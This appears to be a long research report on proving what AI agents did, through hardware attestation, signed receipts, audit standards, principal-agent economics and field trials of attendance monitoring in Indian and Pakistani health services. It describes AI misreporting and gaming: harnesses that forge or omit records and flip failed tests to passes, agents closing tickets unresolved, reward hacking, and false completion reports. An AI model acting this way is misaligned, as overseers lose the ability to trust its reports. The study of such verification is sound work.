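Receipts do not show what software the operator was running. An operator could advertise one model and use a cheaper one, or switch off a safety filter. Remote attestation addresses this with a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer where the hardware isolates programs from the rest of the system.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. When a program loads into the protected area, the hardware computes a hash of its code, called a measurement. After the program produces a response, the hardware platform signs a document containing the measurement and a hash of the input and the response. The user checks the signature with the platform maker's published key. She then compares the measurement with one computed from the program's public source code, and checks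 that the other hash matches the text she sent and received.

Jin and colleagues used this to show that an agent's developer had run a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's responses for unsafe or false content. They built their system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud hardware. Users' checks caught all 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the signed document and all 100 changes to the response.

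Running inside the protected area made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. Each attestation took about 98 milliseconds to create and 5 to check. The largest increase was in hosting cost, which rose from about 1 cent to 19 cents an hour because the guardrail and its supporting software had to fit in protected memory.

But the attested guardrail missed nearly half of the unsafe examples in Jin and colleagues' tests. They therefore warn against treating proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. They also note that a malicious developer can study the public code to find ways around the guardrail.

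An attestation could show that a particular version of the agent's software produced the sentence "I sent the lease," but the sentence could still be false. Attesting the harness would be more useful, since it would give the office manager reason to believe that the vendor had not replaced the program that writes the transcript. It would still not cover the email service. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this technology, places external tools and services outside the trusted boundary.

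In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) compares an agent's signed action record to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, and hardware attestation to a sealed flight recorder. He proposes linking the two by including a hash of the action's outcome in the statement that the hardware signs. In a small test, the checker accepted a valid record, flagged a changed model measurement, and rejected both an old attestation presented as new and a forged outcome attached to a valid attestation. The test used a software imitation of a security chip and a placeholder for the model, so it demonstrated the protocol but not the security of real hardware. Sokolov notes that users would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

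*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) extends attestation from software to behaviour. Its system, designed for agents on shared supercomputers, attests to whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorized job. This comes closer to checking the work than attesting to software does, but an agent can stay within its limits without finishing the job.

### What is in use

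Ordinary transcripts and monitoring tools are in commercial use. Public transparency logs and trusted hardware are too, though mostly for purposes other than checking agents. Figuera also lists products that sign receipts for agents' tool calls, including Pipelock and a gateway from Attested Intelligence, but both keep the signing key on the operator's side.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes K-Veritas, a working example of independent signing in scientific computing. K-Veritas monitors a researcher's program as it runs and records the reported results along with hashes of the program's code, settings and output. An independent service holds the signing key, so the researcher cannot alter the record and sign it again. The service also records failed and interrupted runs, which makes it harder to report only the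 best of many attempts. It cannot count runs made outside the system, and a script that does heavy computation and then prints invented numbers may still pass.

| System | Who holds the signing key | What a valid record establishes | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta's receipts | A signing program beside the agent | A call with these contents passed through the wrapper | Research prototype |
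| Basu's receipts | The harness | The harness recorded this call and this output | Research prototype |
| Sello (Figuera) | The service receiving the call | The service reported receiving this call, with this outcome | Published code, no adoption by services |
| Proof-of-guardrail (Jin and colleagues) | The hardware platform | This program produced this response | Working demonstration |
| K-Veritas (Keita and Homan) | An independent signing service | The observed run produced these results | In use for research results |

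### Standards and legal duties

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has finished a standard for transparency services but not yet one for agent receipts. The finished standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), defines how a service checks a signed statement against its rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Published in June 2026, it covers only software supply chains for simplicity, but describes the design as suitable for wider use.

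Several people have submitted drafts that would apply this or similar designs to agents. An IETF draft lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it, and its publication doesn't imply the organization's approval. The drafts differ mainly in who signs and what they record:

- Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, adapts the supply-chain standard to records of what an agent did and under whose authority.
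- Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, has the agent's operator sign each record. The April draft carried an expiry date of October 15, 2026.
- Mih (2026), in *Agent Action Capsules*, requires records of refusals, blocked actions, errors and timeouts as well as successes.
- *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) covers decisions about whether an agent may use a tool.
- Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, has the user sign the limits of the agent's authority and publish them in a log before the agent starts.

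Nelson's approach would give a checker something to compare the agent's actions with, much as a client's approved care plan does in home care. In the lease example, it could show that the office manager had authorized an email to the landlord, but not that the agent sent one.

A draft on agents' identities and permissions has got further. An IETF working group adopted Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, and has replaced it with its own draft. The July version, short-titled *AI-Auth*, requires tamper-evident audit logs. Each entry must identify the agent, the user it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the authorization decision and the time. The required fields do not include the action's result, so a log could meet this minimum without showing whether the lease went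 out.

US federal guidance is at an earlier stage. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a concept paper on agent identity by April 2026, but no implementation guidance. A federal initiative on standards for AI agents began in February.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The high-risk category includes certain systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, so an agent that emails leases would probably fall outside it. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months. Sahu notes that neither the Act nor ISO 24970, an international standard on AI logging, prescribes a common record format with protection against tampering. An operator might therefore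 be able to comply with logs that it could edit.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

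## What a record can and cannot prove

Signatures and hash chains can show that a log is unaltered. Whether the log proves a claim depends on what the claim covers and who wrote the entries.

### Making a claim specific enough to check

Zhao considers an imaginary firm whose AI agent summarizes a folder of documents and emails some of them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor cannot test this statement as written because it doesn't specify what counts as approval, which months it covers, or which records would show whether it is true.

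Zhao calls a claim auditable when someone has fixed four things before looking at the evidence:

1. the policy, including its version
2. the actions and the period covered
3. the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the rule for reaching a verdict

The method comes from professional auditing. Before accepting certain engagements, an auditor must ask whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence can be obtained. The claim "our agent is safe" fails this initial check, before anyone examines the logs.

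Zhao rewrites the firm's claim to say that whenever the agent emailed an attachment to an outside address in March 2026, it complied with version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server, that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. The narrower claim leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once.

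An auditor can check the claim that every external email complied with the policy against three records: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and a mail gateway's log of every external delivery. One email that broke the policy contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every external email and that each one complied. Otherwise, the auditor cannot decide the claim and names the missing record.

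### One month of email

Zhao then changes the evidence in the auditor's hands. The case is a teaching example, with invented records.

- **Configuration only.** The agent's settings let it email any address and include an approval step. They show what the agent could do, but not what it sent in March, so the claim is undecidable.
- **Three matching records.** For one email, the authorization server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. The recipient and the attachment's hash agree in all three logs. This email complied, but the auditor still has to match every other delivery in March.
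- **A confirmation without a grant.** The agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation of an email to a press address. The gateway delivered it, but the authorization server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant for it. The March claim is contradicted.
- **A lost log.** For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable.
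- **An extra email.** The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. This email is undecidable too.

### Why the agent's own log is not enough

Zhao proves that three conditions are necessary for support. Each proof uses two hypothetical versions of March in which the auditor reads the same records. If the claim is true in one version and false in the other, the auditor has no sound basis for calling it either "supported" or "contradicted".

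The first condition is an independent record. Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log for March, which lists two approved emails. The log would look the same whether the agent sent only those two or also sent an unapproved one and left it out. To support the claim that the agent sent only approved emails, the auditor needs a record that the agent didn't write and that would show the extra email.

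Second, the authorization must be tied to the action's arguments, meaning the details that determine its effect. If the independent records show only that a person approved "an email", they don't prove that she approved this recipient and attachment. Zhao notes that the IETF working group's draft on agent authorization requires logs to include the requested action but doesn't require details such as the recipient.

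The third condition is that the auditor checks completeness separately from integrity. If the agent leaves an email out of the log, the signatures on the other entries are still valid. The latest hash also still matches its outside copy, because it covers only the entries the agent submitted. The log therefore passes its integrity checks in both versions of March.

Meeting all three conditions does not guarantee support. A gateway log is no help if the agent can send email without going through the gateway, and no record shows what the person who approved a grant understood.

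In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between integrity and completeness on working software. They added a hash chain to the records of aider, a harness for coding agents, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. A separate ledger, which recorded the harness's traffic with the model and the programs it ran, exposed the falsification in all 28.

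The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records had this gap or a similar one. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

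Where the second record is made also matters. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result, so the ledger's copy of the model's messages contained the false result. The other half of the ledger had logged the test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs where the software test had failed. An operator could still rewrite a ledger it controls. To check for this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger.

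Zhao's proofs assume that the agent and its operator may omit actions but never invent them. Dai and colleagues' false sentences violate that assumption, as does any agent that reports work it never did. Without the assumption, claims are harder to support, because an entry in the agent's log can't show even that the recorded event happened unless outside evidence backs it up.

### The same test for a home care visit

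In this example, the claim is that the Tuesday visit took place as billed, from 8:02 to 9:58. The policy is the client's approved care plan and the state's billing rules, and the scope is this one visit. The aide and the care agency both gain from the bill, so an independent writer has to be someone or something outside their control.

The table applies this test to the six facts that federal law requires, for a visit recorded with a mobile app.

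| Fact | Where the value comes from | Independent writer? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of service | The aide selects it | No |
| Person receiving it | The aide selects the client | No; a landline or a fixed device in the home gives indirect support |
| Date | The system's clock | Yes |
| Location | The phone's GPS | Yes, for the phone's position |
| Person providing it | The aide's login | No, unless the system adds a biometric check |
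| Start and end times | The system's clock, when the aide checks in and out | Partly; the aide chooses when to check in and out |

Three of the six facts are therefore recorded at least partly by something other than the aide, and all three describe the use of a phone. This independence holds only if the phone supplies true data and nobody at the agency changes the values later. If the agency enters the visit by hand, none of the six facts is recorded independently.

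A hospital record showing that the client was an inpatient all week would contradict the claim that a visit took place as billed. Supporting the claim is much harder, because nobody independent records that the aide helped the client wash and dress. The client could confirm it, unless she is unable to or is taking part in the fraud. The electronic record alone cannot establish whether the visit took place as billed, but it can support the narrower claim that a phone using the aide's login was near the client's home at 8:02 and 9:58.

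The state, as payer, is mainly concerned about invented visits, the reverse of the main concern in the email case. It already has a complete list of the visits it is asked to pay for, and a visit missing from the bills costs it nothing. Omissions matter more to the client whose aide never came.

A state's "verified" status does not prove that a visit record is true, because it depends on whether the required data are present and consistent. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, calls meeting such requirements conformance and distinguishes it from fidelity, which means that the record is true. He made 164 defective variants of three invented decision records and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected every variant with a required field deleted and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the fields for the claim, the rule and the scope were present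 but empty. More elaborate checks can catch more of these defects, but Brandes points out that a false record can pass all of them.

### What monitoring is worth when pay depends on it

Records can also change how people work. Economists study this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (such as an employer) delegates work to an agent (such as an employee) but cannot fully observe it.

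*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) models a principal who sees only the result of the work, which depends on both effort and luck. The worker dislikes both effort and risk. A fixed wage gives her no reason to make the effort, while pay based on results penalizes her for bad luck she could not prevent.

Holmstrom asks when an additional signal, such as a supervisor's report, allows a contract that leaves both sides better off. His answer is that it does so exactly when the signal is informative about effort. Let x be the result, y the signal and a the worker's effort. The signal is uninformative if the joint probability of x and y can be split into two factors:

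f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

Effort appears only in the second factor, which does not involve the signal, so anyone who knows the result learns nothing more about effort from the signal.

Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the machine breaks down, the better contract pays him more when the broken part was not one he looks after. Knowing which part broke therefore protects him as well as motivating him.

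By the same reasoning, a GPS check-in is evidence of a visit because an aide who skipped the visit is less likely to produce one. Copying the check-in into a second database adds no further evidence, and neither does copying an AI agent's transcript into a second log.

Holmstrom shows that any informative signal has some value, however noisy, if it costs nothing to collect and use. The theorem does not give the size of that value, so it cannot justify a particular monitoring system. It also relies on the first-order approach, a mathematical shortcut that replaces the worker's full choice of effort with a condition about small changes in effort. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2018) extends the analysis to cases where the shortcut may fail.

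Most jobs have several parts, and some are easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Such pay may lead teachers to spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity or creative thinking. With one measured and one unmeasured part, the best bonus rate b for the measured part is:

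b = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured parts. r is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The C terms describe how her cost of effort rises. C₁₂ is positive if effort on one part makes the other harder, and negative if it makes the other easier.

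Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the two parts don't affect each other, the numerator is 1. If they compete and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.8, the numerator falls to 0.2, so the employer should offer a much weaker bonus. If they help each other and the ratio is −0.5, it rises to 1.5.

Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, she should pay a fixed price, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Another remedy is to restrict the activities that compete for the worker's time.

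Visit verification records when an aide arrives and leaves, but not whether she bathed the client. She has to be in the home to give a bath, so rewarding attendance may also improve care. But once she is there, she can't spend the time it takes to fix a check-in or wait for the shift to end on the client or her next visit. The theory does not settle which effect is larger.

### Agents that respond to training instead of pay

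Both models assume a worker who wants money, dislikes effort beyond some point, knows how her pay depends on the records, and can turn the job down. Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for a worker who does some work willingly without a bonus, which fits aides who care about their clients. Wages, risk aversion and the option to quit don't apply to an AI agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an AI agent faces no real consequences for breaking an organization's standards of conduct.

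An agent can still depart from what its user wants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this partly to objectives that nobody can write down completely. For example, an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. According to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), an agent can behave this way without deception or any intention to evade the check.

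Part of Holmstrom's argument therefore fails for AI agents, because better information cannot protect them from losing pay through bad luck. Better information can still help a user judge the work or a developer decide what to reward in training.

The multitask result carries over better to AI agents because training can take the place of pay. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car. A developer can reward the car for a fast trip without speeding or crashes, but it is hard to reward it for making room for other drivers.

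Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn this into a formal model. An agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities, and its evaluators measure only some of them. If the user gives a quality the weight w and the evaluators reward it with the weight r, the agent acts as though the weight were:

- λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured quality
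- (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose a user cares equally about reading the contracts and writing a clear report, but the evaluators reward only the report. If w and r are both 1 and λ is 0.6, reading has a weight of 0.4 and the report has a weight of 1. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent spends about 14% of its effort on reading, while the user would want 50%.

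Wang and Huang's proof that this distortion is inevitable assumes that the evaluation does not cover everything the user values. That assumption may not hold in formal verification. The distortion shrinks when work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one. They propose experiments to test the model but report no results.

An aide can react to a new attendance rule the next morning, but adding a log to a finished AI agent gives it no new incentive unless the developer uses the log in training or someone tells the agent about it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) takes a different view and models agents whose behaviour responds to rewards, memory and length of service during use. It claims only that such an agent behaves as if it valued its future, and that researchers can measure this. Its theory assumes that the principal sets the amount of checking, so it does not fully model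 how an agent might adapt to being checked.

### Counting flags and random checks

A checker that is right most of the time can still produce many wrong accusations. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 reports are false. The checker catches 90% of the false reports and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones:

- correct flags: 90% of 100, or 90
- wrong flags: 5% of 900, or 45
- misses: 10

One flag in three is wrong, so automatically refusing payment for every flagged report would penalize 45 honest ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 reports were false, the same checker would produce 9 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones.

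Dai and colleagues measured such rates for readers judging whether someone had altered an agent's record. The table applies those rates to an illustrative set of 1,000 records, 100 of them altered.

| Checker | Altered records caught | Clean records flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 49 | 45 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 49 | 180 | 51 |
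| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 85 | 378 | 15 |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | 37 | 90 | 63 |
| Automatic comparison with an outside ledger | 97% | 0% | 97 | 0 | 3 |

The alterations were carefully made, and newer models may read records better. The ledger's rates come from a different set of runs, in which it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. With so few clean records, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.5%, which would mean about 30 wrong flags here. Even then, the ledger would have a large advantage, because it provides a second account to compare with the first.

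Another approach is to choose a few jobs at random and check each one fully. Suppose, again for illustration, that 5% of jobs are falsely reported and that a full check always finds the falsehood. Each check has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong, so the chance that 20 checks all find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of catching at least one false report is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If 5% of jobs are falsely reported, it takes 59 random checks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 1% are falsely reported, 20 checks have just an 18% chance. Finding nothing in 20 checks is therefore weak reassurance, since it would still happen about one time in 20 if 14% of the reports were false.

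The calculation assumes that the worker can't predict which jobs will be checked and that the rate of false reports stays the same. A software update could change an agent's rate overnight. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes the general point that an AI agent, unlike the worker in standard theory, can change after being given a task.

Random checks can also deter a paid worker from shirking. Holmstrom observes that if a check reveals effort exactly and the penalty can be high enough, even a tiny chance of a check can induce the right effort. In home care, the law limits penalties, and a mistaken check could ruin an honest aide. For an AI agent that penalties don't affect, random checks mainly measure how often its reports are false, unless a developer uses the results to train it.

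## Randomised trials of time-stamped attendance

In a randomised trial, chance decides which workers get a new monitoring system. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so researchers can attribute later differences between them to the monitoring. Congress required electronic visit verification in every state without first testing it in such a trial. The closest randomised evidence comes from trials in which machines recorded the attendance of other workers, most of them in public health services in India and Pakistan.

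Like home care aides, these workers have to be in a certain place at a certain time, with no employer there to see them. The trials are evidence about the people in a verification system, including those who enforce its rules. They are a poor guide to AI agents, because a new log does not by itself give an already trained agent any incentive.

### Nurses and a time clock in Rajasthan

In the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, India, nurses staff small government clinics called subcentres. An earlier survey had found the subcentres closed 56% of the time during working hours, usually because the nurse was absent. In *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) tested a remedy that the district government ran with a local charity, Seva Mandir.

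Seva Mandir installed machines that stamp the date and time, each in a locked case with a password. The nurse had to sign and stamp a register on the wall each day at 9 a.m., between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m., and at 3 p.m. In 33 randomly chosen subcentres with one nurse, the monitoring covered Mondays, when nurses were supposed to have no meetings or field visits. Another 39 served as a comparison group. A parallel experiment in subcentres with two nurses monitored the second nurse on three days a week in 16 subcentres, with 12 others as the comparison group.

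In February 2006, the district's chief health officer announced that nurses' pay would depend on the stamps. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and the government would suspend her if she did so in a second month.

The researchers measured attendance by having field officers visit both groups unannounced, rather than relying on the stamps. The officers took a dated photograph of each subcentre, with the nurse in it if they could find her. The table covers subcentres with one nurse and gives the share of Monday visits on which the officers found her.

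| Period | Monitored nurses present | Comparison nurses present |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |
| July 2007 | about 25% | about 35% |

The early gap is less certain than it looks. Field officers began checking the comparison subcentres only in September 2006 and made few visits that month. Banerjee and colleagues call the gap significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large less than one time in 20, but the margin of error in their table puts it just short of that level. Across all days of the week, however, the early gap was 24 percentage points and clearly significant. Monitored nurses also came in more often on days without monitoring, so they were not just shifting their absences to those days.

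In the subcentres with two nurses, the effect took longer to fade. The monitored nurse's attendance fell from over 60% in May 2006 to about 30% in July 2007, when it was no better than in the comparison group.

### Where the absences went

The official records showed no increase in absence, although this decline should have appeared in the register and led to pay cuts. In February 2006, the second nurses were recorded as present all day on about 50% of monitored days, absent on almost 20%, exempt on about 17% and unable to stamp because of a machine problem on about 3%. Over the following months, increases in recorded exempt days and machine problems accounted for the fall in attendance. The administration docked pay at first, but penalized very few nurses in the later months.

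On an exempt day, a nurse was counted as present because she had other official work. She wrote the reason in the register, and her supervisors at the primary health centre were supposed to confirm it. Banerjee and colleagues asked the supervisors for their own lists of exempt days, but the supervisors refused. The researchers established that official meetings had not become more frequent. The increase was in exempt days attributed to fieldwork, such as surveys and immunization, which nobody could check. Either the supervisors were giving the nurses excuses, or the nurses were inventing excuses and the supervisors were accepting them.

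A nurse whose machine broke could also avoid monitoring by staying away from the subcentre. She did not have to stamp until Seva Mandir repaired or replaced the machine, and she had to be there to meet the repairer. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall, and nurses had told Seva Mandir that they would do this. From September 2007, a nurse had to take a broken machine to a nearby office and collect it within three days.

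Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the health officials gave way because they were the ones who faced the nurses' complaints. The officials could hardly refuse the idea, which had come from the head of the district, but generous exemptions let them follow the rules on paper.

The weak point was therefore the written alternative to a stamp. The nurse wrote it and her own supervisors approved it, much as a care agency approves its own manual entries. The trial did not vary the exemption rules at random, so it cannot prove that exemptions undid the scheme. But the circumstantial evidence is strong, because absences found in unannounced checks rose while recorded absences did not.

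### Fingerprints without penalties

The government of Karnataka, in southern India, designed a system that was harder to evade. *The devil is in the details* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2017) tested it in 140 primary health centres, chosen at random from 322. Each of the 140 received a fingerprint reader and a mobile phone. Employees scanned a thumb when they arrived and when they left, and the phone sent the scans to the state capital every day. The state planned to deduct unauthorised absences from employees' leave, some of which they could otherwise exchange for cash.

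The state never carried out this plan. A deduction could require written notices, time for the employee to reply and the approval of officials in other departments. Officials also feared losing doctors to private practice. The trial is therefore close to a test of recording alone, although some staff may have expected penalties at first.

Recording attendance alone had a modest effect. In unannounced checks, medical staff were present 37% of the time in the comparison centres and 5.5 percentage points more often in the monitored ones. The gain came from nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists, whose attendance was 40% in the comparison centres and 7 points higher in the monitored ones. Doctors were present 31% of the time in the comparison centres, with no clear change in the monitored ones.

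Most of the gain was in punctuality. Medical staff in the monitored centres were 16 percentage points more likely to be present between 9 and 10 a.m., but there was no clear difference later in the day. Nurses told the researchers that they had started taking earlier buses. The overall effect held fairly steady for ten months and then appeared to shrink, as the programme's leadership changed and the researchers gave less support.

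Exemptions were generous here too. A doctor could approve up to five days of outside work a month for himself and two for a nurse. A sub-district health officer had to approve anything more. The state told these officers to do so rarely, but they approved almost every request. The programme's director reprimanded them three times by video conference about poor attendance. They apologised and promised to follow up, but attendance did not rise.

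Dhaliwal and Hanna also compared the fingerprint records with their own checks. In 43% of the cases where they found an employee at work, the device had no scan from that employee all day. Equipment failure probably explains part of this, since the reader and phone were both working in only 66% of checks. In about 7% of the cases where they did not find the employee, the device recorded at least five and a half hours of attendance that day. The researchers infer that these employees had worked outside official hours. If the state had automatically deducted leave based on the scans, it would have penalised many employees who had come to work.

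The state dropped its plan to extend the system. *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which Dhaliwal and Hanna belong, attributes the decision to the failure to enforce penalties. It also states that overall attendance did not increase, whereas the published paper reports a small but statistically significant rise of 3.4 points for all staff.

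### Workers who travel

Unlike nurses who report to the same building every day, health inspectors in Punjab, Pakistan, travel from site to site, as home care aides do. The inspectors are supposed to visit every rural clinic once a month, but before the trial only about 23% of clinics had received their monthly visit.

*Data and Policy Decisions* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a smartphone app that replaced the inspectors' paper forms in 18 randomly chosen districts out of 35. The app attached a time and location to each report, and the inspector had to photograph himself with every employee he marked present. Senior officials could see the results on an online dashboard.

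The researchers measured the effect by sending their own staff to 850 clinics unannounced to interview employees and check the register for the inspector's signature. After six months, inspectors had visited 51.9% of clinics in the app districts during the previous month, compared with 25.5% elsewhere. After a year, the figures were 33.8% and 23.5%. The gap had shrunk by more than half, and what remained could have been due to chance.

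The extra inspections did not clearly increase attendance among clinic staff. The result for doctors depends on the method, because doctors in the app districts were already present more often before the app arrived (41% of the time, against 24% in the comparison districts). Comparing the change in each group shows no benefit, but another standard adjustment for the starting level shows a gain of 10 percentage points. Gulzar, Callen and colleagues (2019) reported suggestive evidence of a 57% increase in doctors' attendance in an earlier draft of the paper, but they warn in the 2020 version that this finding is not robust.

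*Information Technology and Government Decentralization* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Paraguay with workers whose days are more like a home care aide's: government farm advisers, who spend most of their time driving to visit farmers at home. The trial randomly assigned GPS phones to advisers, which let supervisors see where they went and how long they stayed. The share of farmers visited in the previous week rose by 6 percentage points, or 22%, with no sign of shorter visits, even though no pay depended on the data.

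Before the phones were handed out, supervisors named the advisers they most wanted to monitor. For those advisers, the phones increased the share of farmers who received a visit by 15 percentage points, with no clear effect for the rest. Supervisors apparently knew whose behaviour would change, which suggests that if everyone were tracked equally, much of the effort would go to people who don't respond to it.

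### From attendance to care

The time clocks in Rajasthan had no measurable benefit for patients. No more patients came to see the monitored nurses, even while those nurses were coming to work more often. An open subcentre had, on average, fewer than one patient at any given moment. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people may have given up on public clinics, or that the improvement in attendance was too brief for them to notice.

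The results in Karnataka were mixed. Babies born in the areas around monitored centres weighed 67 grams more on average, and the share with a low birth weight was 4.6 percentage points below the comparison group's 17.7%. Both results are significant only at the 10% level and rely on weights that mothers reported for 778 births. There is firmer evidence that the share of women who received the recommended iron and folic acid tablets increased, by 11 percentage points from 39%.

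But families near the monitored centres also paid more for deliveries, and mothers knew less about the state benefits they were entitled to. Dhaliwal and Hanna suspect that some staff made up for the burden of monitoring by charging extra or keeping benefits for themselves. If so, this is an example of the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. The main results from Punjab cover inspections and attendance, but not patients' health.

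### Who applies the penalty

Seva Mandir had more lasting success with teachers in its own schools, where it employed them and set their pay. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) reports that cameras recorded each teacher's attendance every day and that salaries depended on the result. Absence fell by 21 percentage points relative to the comparison schools, and pupils' test scores rose. No government supervisor was involved in turning the attendance record into pay. Teachers and nurses also differ in other ways, so this contrast is suggestive at best.

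Callen and colleagues also tested whether a superior's attention affected doctors' attendance in the 18 districts with the app. The dashboard showed a clinic in red if an inspector had found three or more employees absent, so they compared clinics just above and below this cutoff. Doctors were later present 41% of the time at clinics flagged in red and 24% of the time at those that weren't. This comparison uses only 130 reports and depends on clinics with two and three absences being otherwise alike. The finding weakens when clinics further from the cutoff are included.

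Even an official who reads the data may not be free to act on it. In Punjab, 44% of senior health officials said that a politician had interfered in the previous year when they tried to discipline an employee. A follow-up paper, *The Political Economy of Public Sector Absence* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022), found that the app increased doctors' attendance more in constituencies with closer elections.

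In home care, a hard edit denies claims automatically, which takes this decision away from supervisors. But it also changes what a false record is worth, because a care agency is paid for each recorded visit, whereas the nurses in Rajasthan drew a salary and needed only an excuse for staying away. We therefore can't use a fall in absence among salaried staff to estimate how many false bills visit verification prevents in US homes.

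A trial in tuberculosis clinics in Indian cities comes closest to that question, because the health workers earned a bonus for each new patient they reported, which gave them a reason to invent patients. J-PAL's *Biometric Tracking and Tuberculosis Treatment in India* describes how researchers randomly assigned fingerprint scanners to 34 of 65 areas. Both workers and patients had to scan their fingers. Workers' attendance rose by about 7 percentage points, and patients were 25% less likely to abandon treatment, but cure rates did not change. Bossuroy, Delavallade and Pons (2019), who ran the trial, report in *Biometric Tracking, Healthcare Provision, and Data Quality* that the effects lasted.

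The scanners also reduced the over-reporting of new cases, but only by 20%, even with fingerprints from both the worker and the client. Most visit verification systems do not require a fingerprint from the client, and requiring one would not stop a client who took part in the fraud.

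## Controlled tests of AI agents' completion reports

In controlled tests of AI agents, unlike in the attendance trials, researchers can check every report against a transcript or an end state. Several teams ran such tests in 2025 and 2026 and found rates of false reports ranging from a few percent to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the models, the tasks, the definition of a false report and the set of runs used to calculate each rate.

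### Reviews that the agent could have finished

Smyth and colleagues published OverclaimBench in September 2026. It consists of five tasks in which an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a security review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
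- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next round of work (519 documents)

An agent can finish all of these, because the tools work and each folder is small enough for any of the eight proprietary models to process at once. The prompt includes a request that the agent explain how it scoped its review, and it puts no pressure on the agent to hide anything.

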